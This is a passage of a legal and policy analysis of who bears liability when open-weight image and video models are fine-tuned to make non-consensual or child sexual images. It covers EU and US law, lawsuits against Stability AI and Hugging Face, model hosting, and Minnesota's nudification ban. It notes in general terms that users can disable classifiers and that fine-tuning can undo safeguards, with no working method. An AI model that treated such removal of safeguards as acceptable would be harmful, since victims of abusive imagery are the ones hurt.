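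Computing power is a reasonable measure for duties that are mostly about documentation. A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and the new training data and, for the most advanced models, carry out risk assessments. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, since a day of training was enough for the hobbyist to change the one ability that matters to the girl in the photograph. The guidelines are not binding and concern only the AI Act, so being far below the threshold does not protect a hobbyist from a victim's lawsuit.

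The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements, unless they carry systemic risk. Their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A developer whose licence restricts use generally loses the exemption, but the European Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety or fundamental rights. The developer in the hypothetical case can therefore probably forbid illegal use and keep the exemption.

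California's legislature passed a bill with a similar threshold, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. The original developer would also have had this duty for fine-tuned copies, unless the fine-tuner had spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, in which case the fine-tuner would have counted as the developer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly on the grounds that a small specialised model can be as dangerous as a large one. It would not have helped the girl anyway, because her injury does not meet the bill's definition of a catastrophe.

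### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) uses a test much more closely tied to danger. It makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products marketed on or after 9 December 2026. The original wording left out products marketed on that day, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) added them in May.

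A victim still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, although courts may presume some of this in technically complex cases. The damage must also be of a listed kind, so the girl could claim for medically recognised psychological harm but not for the invasion of her privacy alone.

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This would normally exempt a hobbyist who gives away an adapted model. A company that publishes weights without charge has a weaker claim, because the directive covers products that a business supplies free of charge in the course of commercial activity. Publishing weights to attract customers to paid services looks commercial. If the company's licence restricts use, it might also fail to qualify as open source, since the recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, describe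 open-source licences as letting anyone freely run and change the software. The Commission's guidelines that tolerate safety restrictions concern a different law.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. Where no product safety rule defines a substantial modification, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. The amount of computing power used does not matter, so a single day of training can be enough.

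These provisions may leave the girl with no one to sue. The original developer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it marketed the model, and the hobbyist who changed the model is exempt because he wasn't acting commercially. If the user ran the model at home, no one else in the chain clearly counts as a manufacturer. She is better off in the website version, because a business that builds non-commercial open-source software into its product is liable for defects in that software.

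The directive's definition of control weakens the developer's defence. A manufacturer keeps control over modifications that it "authorises or consents to", and it cannot argue that a defect arose later if the defect results from a substantial modification within its control. An open licence authorises everyone to modify the model, so a literal reading would make a commercial developer answer for every fine-tuned version. The developer would reply that general permission is not consent to a particular change. The recitals support this reply by analogy, because under them a manufacturer does not consent to an added component merely by making the addition technically possible. This narrower reading is more plausible, since under the literal one the rule that shifts liability to modifiers would hardly ever apply to openly licensed software.

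The reference to the manufacturer's risk assessment creates a different problem because, taken alone, it rewards a thin assessment. If a developer predicted in writing that people would retrain its model on pornography, the hobbyist's change may count as foreseen and therefore not substantial, while a developer that never considered the possibility can call the same change unforeseen. A developer that foresaw the change and built good safeguards should still do well on the main issue of whether the original model was defective.

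The user's crime matters a great deal on that issue. Under the directive, a product must be as safe as the public is entitled to expect in reasonably foreseeable use. The recitals extend this to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration. Making sexual images of a neighbour's child is a deliberate crime, which is very different from such a lapse. However, the directive also covers software that hackers can exploit, and they too act deliberately and illegally. Once a court finds a defect, a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. A victim could argue that people expect an image generator not to undress children, just as they expect a product to resist intruders. The argument is stronger against an operator's finished app than against a file of weights, because the public may have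 no particular expectations of the weights.

### California's AB 316 and the AI LEAD Act

California has since enacted AB 316, a much narrower rule than SB 1047. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute does not divide liability between developers and modifiers, and all defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault. Losing the autonomy defence would hardly matter in the hypothetical case, because a person chose the photograph and asked for the result. It could matter more when a chatbot invents an accusation in response to an innocent question.

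The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go much further by classifying AI systems as products and letting victims sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn and similar faults. A deployer (roughly, someone who uses or runs the system) would be liable as a developer after substantially modifying the system or intentionally misusing it. This rule fits an operator who retrains a model for its own website better than it fits a hobbyist who only publishes a file. The bill also counts mental anguish as harm, which would remove one of the difficulties the girl would face under the European directive.

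| Rule | What makes a fine-tuner responsible | Likely result in the hypothetical case |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act guidelines | Using more than a third of the original training compute | The developer stays the provider of the original; the hobbyist has no provider's duties |
| EU Product Liability Directive | An unforeseen change that alters or raises the risk, followed by commercial supply | The hobbyist is exempt if the model is free and non-commercial; the developer can blame the later change; the operator answers for the website |
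| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than $10 million and at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations | No effect, because the harm is not a catastrophe |
| AB 316 | No new basis for liability | Nobody can blame the model itself, but everyone can blame the user |
| AI LEAD Act (proposed) | Substantial modification or intentional misuse by a deployer | The hobbyist may be liable as a developer, and the developer for any defect in its own design |

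### Negligence, defective design and component parts

Until Congress passes such a law, an American victim must rely mainly on state law. In a negligence claim, she must show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it failed to act as a reasonable company would have, and that this failure caused her injury. The duty is often the hardest part to show, because people ordinarily have no duty to protect strangers from criminals. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court refused to hold gunmakers liable to shooting victims for careless marketing. But a company can owe a duty when its own conduct creates the danger. If the company's conduct was careless precisely because a certain crime was likely, that crime doesn't automatically break the chain of causation.

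A design-defect claim focuses on the product. In many states, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. Other states also consider how safe an ordinary consumer expects the product to be. Manufacturers must allow for foreseeable misuse as well as proper use, so carmakers must design for collisions. Courts are more hesitant to hold manufacturers liable when the misuse is a deliberate crime, and they disagree about whether software is a product.

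A base model inside another company's app also resembles a component, such as an engine or an industrial chemical. Under the usual American rule, the supplier of a component is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the finished product and the integration caused the defect. A supplier of a sound, general-purpose component does not have to police what its customers build. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a claim of this kind proceed against Google in the Character.AI suicide case, because the boy's mother alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the chatbot. The judge had not yet weighed any evidence for that allegation.

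A developer that only publishes weights takes no part in integrating them into anything, so a victim would have to prove that the base model was defective when it left the developer. The developer in the hypothetical case has a good argument that it was not, because it had removed the sexual material that the hobbyist then added. A developer that released a model already able to make explicit images has a weaker argument. In either case, the victim would also face the limits that many states place on negligence claims for purely emotional injury.

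### The claims against Stability AI

The plaintiffs suing xAI added Stability AI to their case in July 2026 and are making claims against it under several of these theories. NPR reports that they accuse both companies of negligence, defective design and producing CSAM, among other things. According to Lieff Cabraser, the plaintiffs want to represent a separate nationwide class of people whose childhood photographs were turned into sexual images by apps built on Stability AI's models.

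The federal claim for producing CSAM looks weaker against Stability AI than against xAI, because a company that publishes weights does not generate the images that other people make with them. The allegation that Stability AI trained early models on abuse images doesn't solve this problem, because nobody alleges that these plaintiffs appeared in the training data. The claim would be stronger if the app had sent its requests to Stability AI's own servers, but the plaintiffs' lawyers describe a case about open weights.

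The negligence and design claims rest on a sequence of releases. Stable Diffusion 1.0 came out in August 2022 with a licence, a user agreement and a classifier meant to block explicit images. Kamachee and colleagues judge that none of these was a substantial barrier, since anyone who downloaded the model could disable the classifier. In November 2022 Stability AI released version 2.0, after filtering adult content out of the training data. NPR cites a report from the time that the company did this to limit the model's ability to generate CSAM. Users complained, and the plaintiffs allege that the company then removed the restrictions in its next release to win them back.

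If the plaintiffs prove this, they will have unusually good evidence on two points that are normally hard to prove. Stability AI could hardly call the risk unforeseeable if it had changed a product to reduce it. The plaintiffs also wouldn't need an expert to propose a reasonable alternative design, because the company had already built and released one. Annika Martin, one of their lawyers, told NPR that the company "knew exactly how to rein this behavior in" and chose profit instead.

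Stability AI did not respond to CyberScoop, but it told NPR that any suggestion that safety is not a top priority is "categorically wrong". It also said that it has "implemented robust safeguards" and works with civil society groups to strengthen them. This general denial doesn't explain why the filter changed.

The company gave a more specific reason when it announced version 2.1 in December 2022. It said the earlier filter had removed many ordinary pictures of people, which made the model worse at depicting them, and that the new filter still removed adult content but made fewer mistakes. If version 2.1 is the release the plaintiffs mean, this is a serious defence, because an alternative design has to be reasonable as well as safer, and an image generator that draws people badly is much less useful. Complaints about nudity were also not the only reason for version 2.0's poor reception.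 One of the online posts that Kamachee and colleagues quote calls it poor for celebrities and artists too.

Even on the plaintiffs' account, the defendant could have wanted customers who dislike filters without wanting customers who abuse children, since most demand for explicit images is presumably for lawful pictures of adults. That would probably defeat a claim of aiding and abetting, as similar reasoning did in *Smith & Wesson*. It would not defeat a negligence claim, which requires no bad purpose.

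The plaintiffs also need to connect the change to their own injuries. For the three in Tennessee, that depends largely on which model powered the app the offender used. If it was a version 1 model from 2022, the later loosening of the filter did not affect their images, and the claim would have to rest on the model's original release. Stability AI says RunwayML released version 1.5. If the app used a later model, the alleged rollback becomes central to the claim.

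### What safeguards could have achieved

A developer who releases open weights can use only safeguards that remain in place after the model is downloaded. A filter that checks prompts or outputs is useful on an operator's server, but users who run the model on their own computers can leave it out. Casper and colleagues add that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make harmful adaptation more burdensome. The legal standard doesn't require more than this, because a precaution can be reasonable without being perfect.

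The best evidence on filtering training images comes from Stable Diffusion. Kamachee and colleagues searched CivitAI for explicit images tagged with each version and found at least 179,345 results for version 1 models and 128 for version 2, a ratio of about 1,400 to one. They also counted 37,075 models fine-tuned from version 1 for explicit content and 186 from version 2. They conclude from these counts that filtering training data works.

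The conclusion is sound, but the ratio exaggerates the filter's effect because few people used version 2 for anything. The site had 0.49 explicit models for every non-explicit one among those based on version 1, compared with 0.20 among those based on version 2. These figures imply that version 2 also had roughly 80 times fewer non-explicit models. Relative to non-explicit models, explicit ones were about two-fifths as common for the filtered version as for the unfiltered one. That is still a large reduction, and it would understate the filter's effect if the filter was why people avoided version 2.

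The study is mainly about video, where the authors see the pattern of 2022 repeating. In October 2025 they identified ten families of open-weight video models, each with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month on Hugging Face. They then searched six Reddit forums, CivitAI and an archive of CivitAI's models, and compared each family's share of the explicit results with its share of the other results. A ratio above 1 means a family is overrepresented in the explicit results. The table gives the ratios for the four families the study highlights.

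| Model family | Reddit searches | Models on CivitAI and the archive | Videos on CivitAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | 1.90 | 0.89 | No data |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |

Wan is the only model family above 1 on every measure. It accounted for 94 percent of the explicit videos on CivitAI, but also for 91 percent of the other videos, so its dominance there mostly reflects its popularity. The evidence against HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video is thin, since each exceeds 1 on only one measure. The study also had to use explicit content in general as a stand-in for non-consensual content, and much of that explicit content may be lawful. The data firmly support the narrower claim that most of this material comes from a few developers' models, so those developers' choices affect much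 of it.

Four of the ten developers' technical reports mentioned filtering training data, none in more than a paragraph. Only Nvidia's Cosmos reported training the model to suppress such content, and only CogVideoX reported any relevant testing. None described testing what the model could do after someone had fine-tuned it, which is the most important test for open weights. The researchers wrote to all ten developers and received one short reply. A developer may have taken precautions that its English-language report doesn't mention, but in a lawsuit it would have to produce its records, and without any it would have trouble showing reasonable care.

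Alibaba reported filtering explicit content from all of Wan's training data, yet Wan became the favourite. Either the filter was weak or fine-tuners taught the model what the filter had removed, and Alibaba has published too little to tell which. A developer therefore can't rely merely on having filtered its data. Researchers have also developed ways to suppress a capability after training. Most are fragile, but in one experiment that Kamachee and colleagues cite, an image model resisted up to 2,500 steps of retraining on explicit content and could still learn from harmless pictures.

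For text models, the effect of filtering training data depends on what the developer removes. Casper and colleagues report that removing whole fields of science or engineering can give lasting protection, while removing toxic language, or only a niche topic, does not. One filtering method used less than 1 percent as much computing power as the training run that followed, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. The field is young, and developers seldom publish enough detail to explain such differences.

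Casper and colleagues also consider it an open question how well filtering can limit a dangerous ability that is closely tied to a useful one, as attacking computer systems is to defending them. Generating sexual images of children depends on a narrower combination of concepts. A developer can remove one of them, adult nudity, and most users would probably lose less as a result.

### Would another model have served?

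A victim who proves that a developer left out a reasonable safeguard must still show that the omission made a difference in her case, and she may first have to find out which model made the image. In March, the Tennessee plaintiffs attributed their images to xAI's technology, available through an app (Lieff Cabraser, *LCHB Files Class Action o/b/o Minor Victims*, 2026). The July complaint newly alleges that the app relied on Stability AI's tools. Both may be true, since an app can use more than one company's models, but the change illustrates how little a victim can tell from outside about which models an app uses.

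American courts have occasionally let plaintiffs recover without identifying which manufacturer harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken the drug DES could not tell whose pills had injured them, so California's highest court let them recover from its makers according to market share. Courts have mostly limited that approach to practically identical products, which image models with different training data and safeguards are not. It is usually better to identify the model through evidence. Police may find it on the user's computer, and a court can order an app's owner to disclose which model the app ran.

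The harder objection to holding the original developer liable is that the user would have made the same image with a competitor's model. The law doesn't excuse an arsonist because someone else was about to burn down the same house, but in a negligence case the court compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had been careful. If careful filtering by Stability AI would only have led the app's owner to choose a different model, the filter would have protected nobody. This argument was weak in August 2022, when few comparable open models existed, but it gets stronger each time another developer carelessly releases one. Awkwardly, it lets each developer cite the carelessness of all the others in its own defense.

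Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards are still useful once an unsafe model is available. They cite research on piracy in which removing links to illegal copies from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent, even though determined users could still find the copies. The comparison is imperfect because people who want abuse images have no legal version to buy. It fits better for teenagers who use an app on impulse, and Kamachee and colleagues note that many offenders are minors.

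Stable Diffusion's history supports both sides. After version 2.0 came out, people making explicit images do seem to have used a different model, as the objection predicts, but it was mostly version 1, from the same product line. A developer's argument that care would have been useless is much less persuasive when it relies on the developer's own earlier release than when it relies on another developer's model.

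Statistics about users in general may still not be enough to prove an individual victim's case. Suppose a safeguard would have prevented 30 percent of the abuse images that people made with a model. Any one victim can show only a 30 percent chance that it would have prevented the images of her, which falls short of the civil standard of more likely than not. Unless victims have better evidence about their own offenders, they all lose, and the developer pays nothing even though its omission caused nearly a third of the harm.

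## When is a platform liable for the models it hosts?

If the hobbyist is anonymous and the developer can blame the later change, the girl's lawyer will look next at the platform that listed the adapted model. The platform can be found, probably has money, and could have removed the model at any time. US and EU law largely shield platforms from liability for what strangers upload, at least until they learn of a problem. But lawmakers wrote those rules with posts, pictures and songs in mind, and identifying what is illegal about a model is much harder.

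Hugging Face, the largest general platform, hosted about 300,000 models in August 2023 and now advertises more than two million. CivitAI specialises in image models. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how, besides storing files, Hugging Face rents out hardware by the hour for running models in web apps, and CivitAI lets visitors generate images and offer "bounties" for models they want. A platform that runs a model for visitors is acting as an operator and can be liable as one. Liability is harder to determine when a platform only stores the file.

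### Content and tool

In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open text model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the message board 4chan. He let the model post there more than 30,000 times and uploaded it to Hugging Face, which had no content policy that covered it. The company's chief executive first proposed keeping the model online with more warnings and without the one-click demo, but staff later blocked it altogether. One user objected that "a model is a tool", which others could use for research on detecting hate speech.

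Gorwa and Veale argue that a model is both a tool and a kind of content. It can memorise parts of its training data and reproduce them when given a suitable prompt. Researchers found that GPT-J, the model Kilcher adapted, had memorised at least 1 percent of its data. A model can also reconstruct content that never appeared in that form in its training data, such as a biography pieced together from several sources. Gorwa and Veale compare memorised material that is easy to retrieve to a compressed file, which the law should treat like the original. They find the case of reconstruction much less clear. In practice, a host can seldom see the training data.

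They distinguish three things a moderator could judge about a model as a tool: what the uploader intended, what people have done with the model, and what they are likely to do with it. These roughly match intent, knowledge and strict liability in law. In the hypothetical case, a check of intended use would find nothing wrong with the hobbyist's description. A moderator would learn of actual misuse only if somebody traced an image back to the file. A check of likely use would catch the file, but it would also catch many lawful models with the same capability.

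### Is a file of weights a copy?

A host distributes an illegal copy if the model contains one; otherwise, it is at most helping users to make one. The English High Court addressed this issue in *Getty Images v Stability AI* in November 2025. Getty, a photo agency, had also sued over training, but *Getty v Stability AI*, a note by the law firm Milbank, records that an earlier ruling found "strong support" in the evidence for the view that no training took place in the UK. Getty dropped that claim during the trial. Its remaining argument was that Stability AI had imported an infringing copy by making Stable Diffusion available for download in Britain.

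The judge accepted that an infringing copy can be intangible, so the law can cover a file as well as a book. But she held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy because they stored only what the model had learned from its training images, not Getty's photographs. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

A week after the Getty judgment, a Munich court reached the opposite result about the lyrics of nine German songs in OpenAI's models. Simple prompts returned the lyrics, so the court held that the weights contained copies. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the evidence of memorisation was so different. Together they suggest that the same model file might be an infringing copy of one picture repeated often in the training data, but not of a million others. A host can't tell which works are copied by looking at the file.

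The statutes on CSAM are broader. Gorwa and Veale point out that English law treats data "capable of conversion" into an indecent image as if it were the image, and they think some models would undoubtedly qualify. The US federal definition has similar wording. The argument that a model counts as an image is strongest for an add-on that returns abuse images of one child in response to a single trigger word. It is weak for the hobbyist's model, since the user has to add a photograph and an instruction, and calling that a conversion of the file is strained. A very broad reading would make many ordinary image models contraband, and Parliament would then hardly have needed its new offence of supplying tools made to create CSAM.

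### Section 230 and uploaded models

An American host's first defence against a victim's lawsuit is Section 230. The host has a much stronger defence than an operator, because it did not generate the image and someone else supplied the model file. The victim could reply that she is suing over what the file does, not over anything it communicates. A federal appeals court accepted a similar distinction in 2019, when it held that Section 230 did not protect Amazon from a claim about a headlamp that caught fire. The court reasoned that the claim concerned the sale of a defective product, not the publication of a listing. Amazon still won the case on other grounds.

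With a model, though, the product is a file of information. The closest precedent is probably a case about Apple's app store. Users who had lost cryptocurrency to a fake wallet app sued Apple for offering it, and in 2024 the Ninth Circuit held in an unpublished decision that Section 230 barred their main claims. Like the model, the app was a harmful tool that a stranger had uploaded. On that reasoning, the host in the hypothetical case would very likely defeat the girl's negligence claim, even if it had ignored complaints.

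Section 230 protects a platform less when the platform contributes something of its own. If CivitAI itself had offered a prize for the best add-on depicting a named actress, the result would be hard to describe as purely a user's content. A bounty that one user offers to another through a neutral form is closer to the protected comments box on the Roommates site. Section 230 also doesn't apply to copyright claims.

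### Notice and removal

For copyright claims, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 protects a host from damages over infringing material that a user stored on its system. To qualify, the host must register an agent to receive complaints, have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts, and remove material promptly once it receives a valid notice or otherwise learns of the infringement. It also must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It has no general duty to search for infringing files. Since *Cox*, hosts need this protection less against claims that they contributed to other people's infringement, but they still need it when a copyright owner alleges that the host itself copied or distributed a work.

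Since May 2026, the federal Take It Down Act has also required many platforms to remove a non-consensual intimate image, real or faked, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. A woman could use this to get sexual sample images of her removed from a model's page, but the Act doesn't mention the model that made them.

The EU's Digital Services Act applies one rule to all kinds of illegal content. A host is not liable for what a user stores if it does not actually know the content is illegal and removes it promptly once it finds out. In a claim for damages, the host also loses protection if it knew facts that made the illegality apparent. A notice counts as knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Governments may not impose a general duty on hosts to monitor the content they store.

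Gorwa and Veale argued in 2023 that the EU's Digital Services Act largely overlooked model platforms. Its heaviest duties, including assessing the risks a service creates, apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub, the software-sharing site, reported 11 to 12 million. Smaller hosts must still follow the basic rules on notices of illegal content. Counting users badly understates a model platform's influence, because a model affects most people through the few who download it.

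The hosting exemption also has a gap for personal data, which matters for models of real people. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an anonymous user of Russmedia's Romanian advertising site had posted a false advertisement offering a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint. The court still held that the site was responsible under data protection law, should have checked such sensitive advertisements before publishing them, and could not rely on the hosting exemption to escape that duty. A page that offers an add-on under a real woman's name, with sexual samples, closely resembles that advertisement. It is less certain that the weights alone are personal data.

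### What a notice about a model would have to show

A host can often see that a reported picture is illegal, but someone complaining about a model has to identify the file and explain why the file itself is illegal, not just something a user made with it. The evidence they need depends on what they allege.

| Allegation | What the notice would need | Can the host check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model contains a protected work | The work, and a prompt that reliably returns it | Yes, by running the model |
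| The model contains an abuse image | Evidence that a known image comes back out | Hardly, because a successful test would create CSAM |
| The file exists to make sexual images of a real person | The name, samples, trigger word or training pictures, and a statement that she did not consent | Usually, from the page |
| Somebody used the model for a crime | Police or forensic evidence linking an image to the file | Perhaps, but this proves misuse and not that the file is illegal |

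Only the third kind of complaint resembles an ordinary notice. In the hypothetical case, the girl's parents could make only the fourth kind, and only if police had found the file on the neighbour's computer. Their notice would show that one person misused a model with many lawful users. The same would be true of the base model and perhaps of the image-editing program he opened afterwards. A European host could reasonably answer that this misuse doesn't make the file illegal.

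A host shouldn't be free to ignore people who report a model, because their notice gives it a specific reason to look at the model's page, the comments and the uploader's other files. Suppose it finds the comments full of people asking for younger faces and the uploader helping them. In Germany, keeping the file online after that could be evidence of the conditional intent needed for aiding.

Since October 2021, section 127 of the German criminal code has also punished anyone who operates an online platform for trading goods or content if the platform's purpose is to enable or promote certain offences, including some that involve CSAM. The basic penalty is up to five years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to connect the operator to a particular sale, which is the usual difficulty in proving aiding. The offence would cover a forum set up to exchange add-ons for generating abuse images, if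 those add-ons served a listed offence. It would not cover Hugging Face, even if it had overlooked many such add-ons, because enabling crime is not the platform's purpose.

### EVOX sues the whole chain

A copyright case in California shows how a plaintiff can divide these theories among several defendants. In July 2026, EVOX Productions, which licenses its photographs of new cars to dealers and websites, sued Stability AI, Runway, Hugging Face and the art site DeviantArt. Its *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026) alleges that one part of LAION-5B, the list of image links used to train Stable Diffusion, pointed to 103,957 of the company's photographs.

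On 12 October, Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt moved to dismiss the claims. Their arguments in the table come from PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). EVOX also accuses all four defendants of removing copyright information from its photographs.

| Defendant and role | Main claims | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Stability AI, developer | Copied the photographs for training, produced imitations, and induced users to infringe | Training was fair use; the training claim is too late; the outputs share only a "look"; users generate them; *Cox* defeats the contributory claim |
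| Runway, co-developer | The same | Similar arguments, and it did not train the model |
| DeviantArt, operator of the image generator DreamUp | The same | Similar arguments, and it only used a model that others had trained |
| Hugging Face, host | Distributed a dataset containing 225 of the photographs, and contributed to infringement by hosting Stable Diffusion | None |

EVOX claims that Hugging Face infringed directly by distributing Stanford Cars, a dataset of 8,144 pictures, because the download contains the photographs themselves. For hosting Stable Diffusion, it accuses Hugging Face only of contributing to infringement by others. EVOX also alleges that Stable Diffusion can reproduce training images, but it has not sued Hugging Face for distributing copies inside the model's weights.

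The contributory claim against the host looks very weak after *Cox*. Hugging Face hosts a vast number of lawful models, so its service is not tailored to infringement. The main evidence that it encouraged infringement is a 2022 post in which it said it was "looking forward to the full public release of Stable Diffusion", which shows enthusiasm for the model but not for copying car photographs.

The dataset claim is stronger, partly because EVOX alleges that Hugging Face did not register a DMCA agent until 17 April 2025, by which time people had downloaded the dataset more than 5,000 times. If so, the company cannot use the DMCA's protection for that period. Only a small part of the 90,000 or more downloads that EVOX alleges happened in that period, but fixed damages for copyright infringement depend on the number of works, not downloads. At the maximum of $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed,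 225 photographs could cost Hugging Face nearly $34 million, if EVOX qualifies for such damages and the court counts every photograph separately. Hugging Face could have replied that the uploader did the copying and that its servers only responded automatically, since the Ninth Circuit requires some active conduct for direct infringement.

Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *EVOX Productions secures default in copyright suit v. Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face failed to answer the complaint and that the court's clerk entered a default. This is a procedural step and not yet a judgment. The court can set the default aside for good cause. Otherwise, it must still decide whether to enter judgment and for how much. The default therefore doesn't establish whether hosting a model or dataset is infringement. A related case may clarify the question for datasets. According to Chat GPT Is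 Eating the World's *Was ImageNet offered illegally* (2026), a judge has let EVOX's direct infringement claim proceed against Stanford University over the ImageNet dataset.

Stability AI's reliance on *Cox* is easier to dispute than Hugging Face's would be. EVOX cites an interview in which Stability AI's former chief executive, Emad Mostaque, said the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), a federal judge in California relied partly on that remark when he let artists proceed with a claim that the company had induced infringement by giving Stable Diffusion away. *Cox* still allows liability for inducement, so the remark still matters. But it reads more like a boast about compression than an invitation to copy, and *Cox* makes it harder for EVOX to make up for that weakness with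 evidence that Stability AI knew about infringement or failed to install filters.

DeviantArt may have the best factual defence to the training claim. EVOX's own complaint quotes DeviantArt's chief technology officer saying that the company "did not fine tune [Stable Diffusion] at all". DeviantArt made a similar argument in *Andersen* but failed to get the case dismissed. JD Supra's *Andersen v. Stability AI* explains that the judge would have had to study technical papers to assess the argument, at a stage when he had to accept the plaintiffs' plausible allegations.

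Stability AI argues that EVOX brought its training claim too late. Copyright owners have three years to sue, and Stability AI says its model and the LAION lists were public by October 2022. EVOX says it could not have discovered the copying until July 2023. It filed on 2 July 2026, so even by its own account the claim was only just in time. The defendants have given notice of a hearing on 11 January 2027, and the court had not ruled on their motions when PayAuthors described them in mid-October.

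### What platforms do in practice

In 2025 researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models made to produce images of identifiable people, from celebrities to Instagram users with small followings. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, mostly from CivitAI, and 96 percent of the models depicted women. These figures don't measure abuse directly, because not every image from such a model is sexual and one person may download a file several times. But the researchers found that many of the models were meant for sexual images, although the platforms' rules banned non-consensual ones. A host could check model pages for people's names, which are about the easiest warning sign to look for.

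CivitAI changed its policy within weeks, mainly because of payment companies. In May 2025 its card processor cut it off over the sexual content it allowed. The site then banned all models and images depicting real people, saying prospective payment partners required it. It also cited new laws, and the president had signed the Take It Down Act that same month, so payment companies may not have been the only reason. Still, no court had held CivitAI liable for hosting a model. A payment company can cut off a platform without proving knowledge or intent, and Section 230 doesn't stop it from doing so.

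That makes payment companies effective but crude regulators. The ban covered satire and flattering portraits along with pornography, and a creator who lost a lawful model could not appeal to the card processor. In July 2025, 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, which depends much less on selling images to the public. Moving a model takes some effort and may shrink its audience, so the ban probably reduced casual use, though nobody appears to have measured by how much.

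Individual creators may also be unsure what the platforms expect of them. For *Policy or Community*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people in the United States who adapt image models out of personal interest. They generally supported rules against explicit harm, but said they had no clear way to check whether a model was safe. They were unsure how to divide responsibility with whoever had trained the original model, and relied on their own judgment, their audience's reactions and the norms of their communities. They used tools for labelling a model's origins partly to protect themselves and build a reputation.

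These volunteers were willing to discuss responsibility with academics, so they are presumably more careful than the average uploader and tell us little about people who make abusive models. The study is more informative about where they publish. Twelve of the 19 shared models in private groups on the chat service Discord, and six of those used no other outlet. Kang and colleagues recruited mainly through Discord and similar sites, which inflates that share. Even so, a rule that makes public hosts check every model would miss files that circulate only in private groups, where a victim is also least likely to find the model and send a notice.

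## What happens when a statute bans supplying the tool?

A supplier that did not want its customers to commit crimes usually escapes liability for helping them. A legislature can remove that defence by making it unlawful to supply the tool. A court then examines what the tool does or is for, and the prosecutor need not prove that the supplier wanted anyone to misuse it. US copyright law has worked this way since 1998, when Congress banned trafficking in devices that break the digital locks on films and music.

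Minnesota has banned technology for "nudification", the use of AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes the statute as a shift from prohibiting harmful conduct to targeting the technology that makes it possible.

### Minnesota's ban

Three women targeted by the same man testified for the bill. According to the *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, one of them told legislators that he had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account and made pornographic images and videos of her. He had done the same to more than 80 other women. The House passed the bill with one vote against, and the Senate passed it unanimously. The governor signed it on 7 May 2026, and it took effect on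 1 August.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* bars anyone who owns or controls a website, application, software, program or other service from letting a user access, download or use it to nudify an image, and from nudifying one on a user's behalf. It also bars anyone from advertising such a service. An image is nudified if it shows an intimate part that the original image of an identifiable person did not show, and a reasonable person would believe that the part belongs to that person. The definition of intimate parts comes from Minnesota's criminal code. It includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast as well as the genitals, and doesn't distinguish women's breasts from men's.

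The statute requires no mental state, so a company can break it without knowing or suspecting what a user did. It has no exception for cases where the person pictured consents, and no defence for a company that took reasonable precautions. Its one exemption covers services that require "technical skill", meaning that a human creator must apply substantial skill and judgment of their own to shape the output. The ban therefore doesn't cover someone who paints a nude body onto a photograph by hand in ordinary editing software.

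The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so a service that 1,000 people misused once each could face up to $500 million. The person shown in the image can also sue for up to three times their actual losses, including mental anguish, and for punitive damages and lawyers' fees. They don't have to prove that anybody shared the image. The statute doesn't change Section 230, so an operator can still argue that the image is the user's content, though that argument is difficult when the operator's own servers generated it.

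### Which suppliers does it cover?

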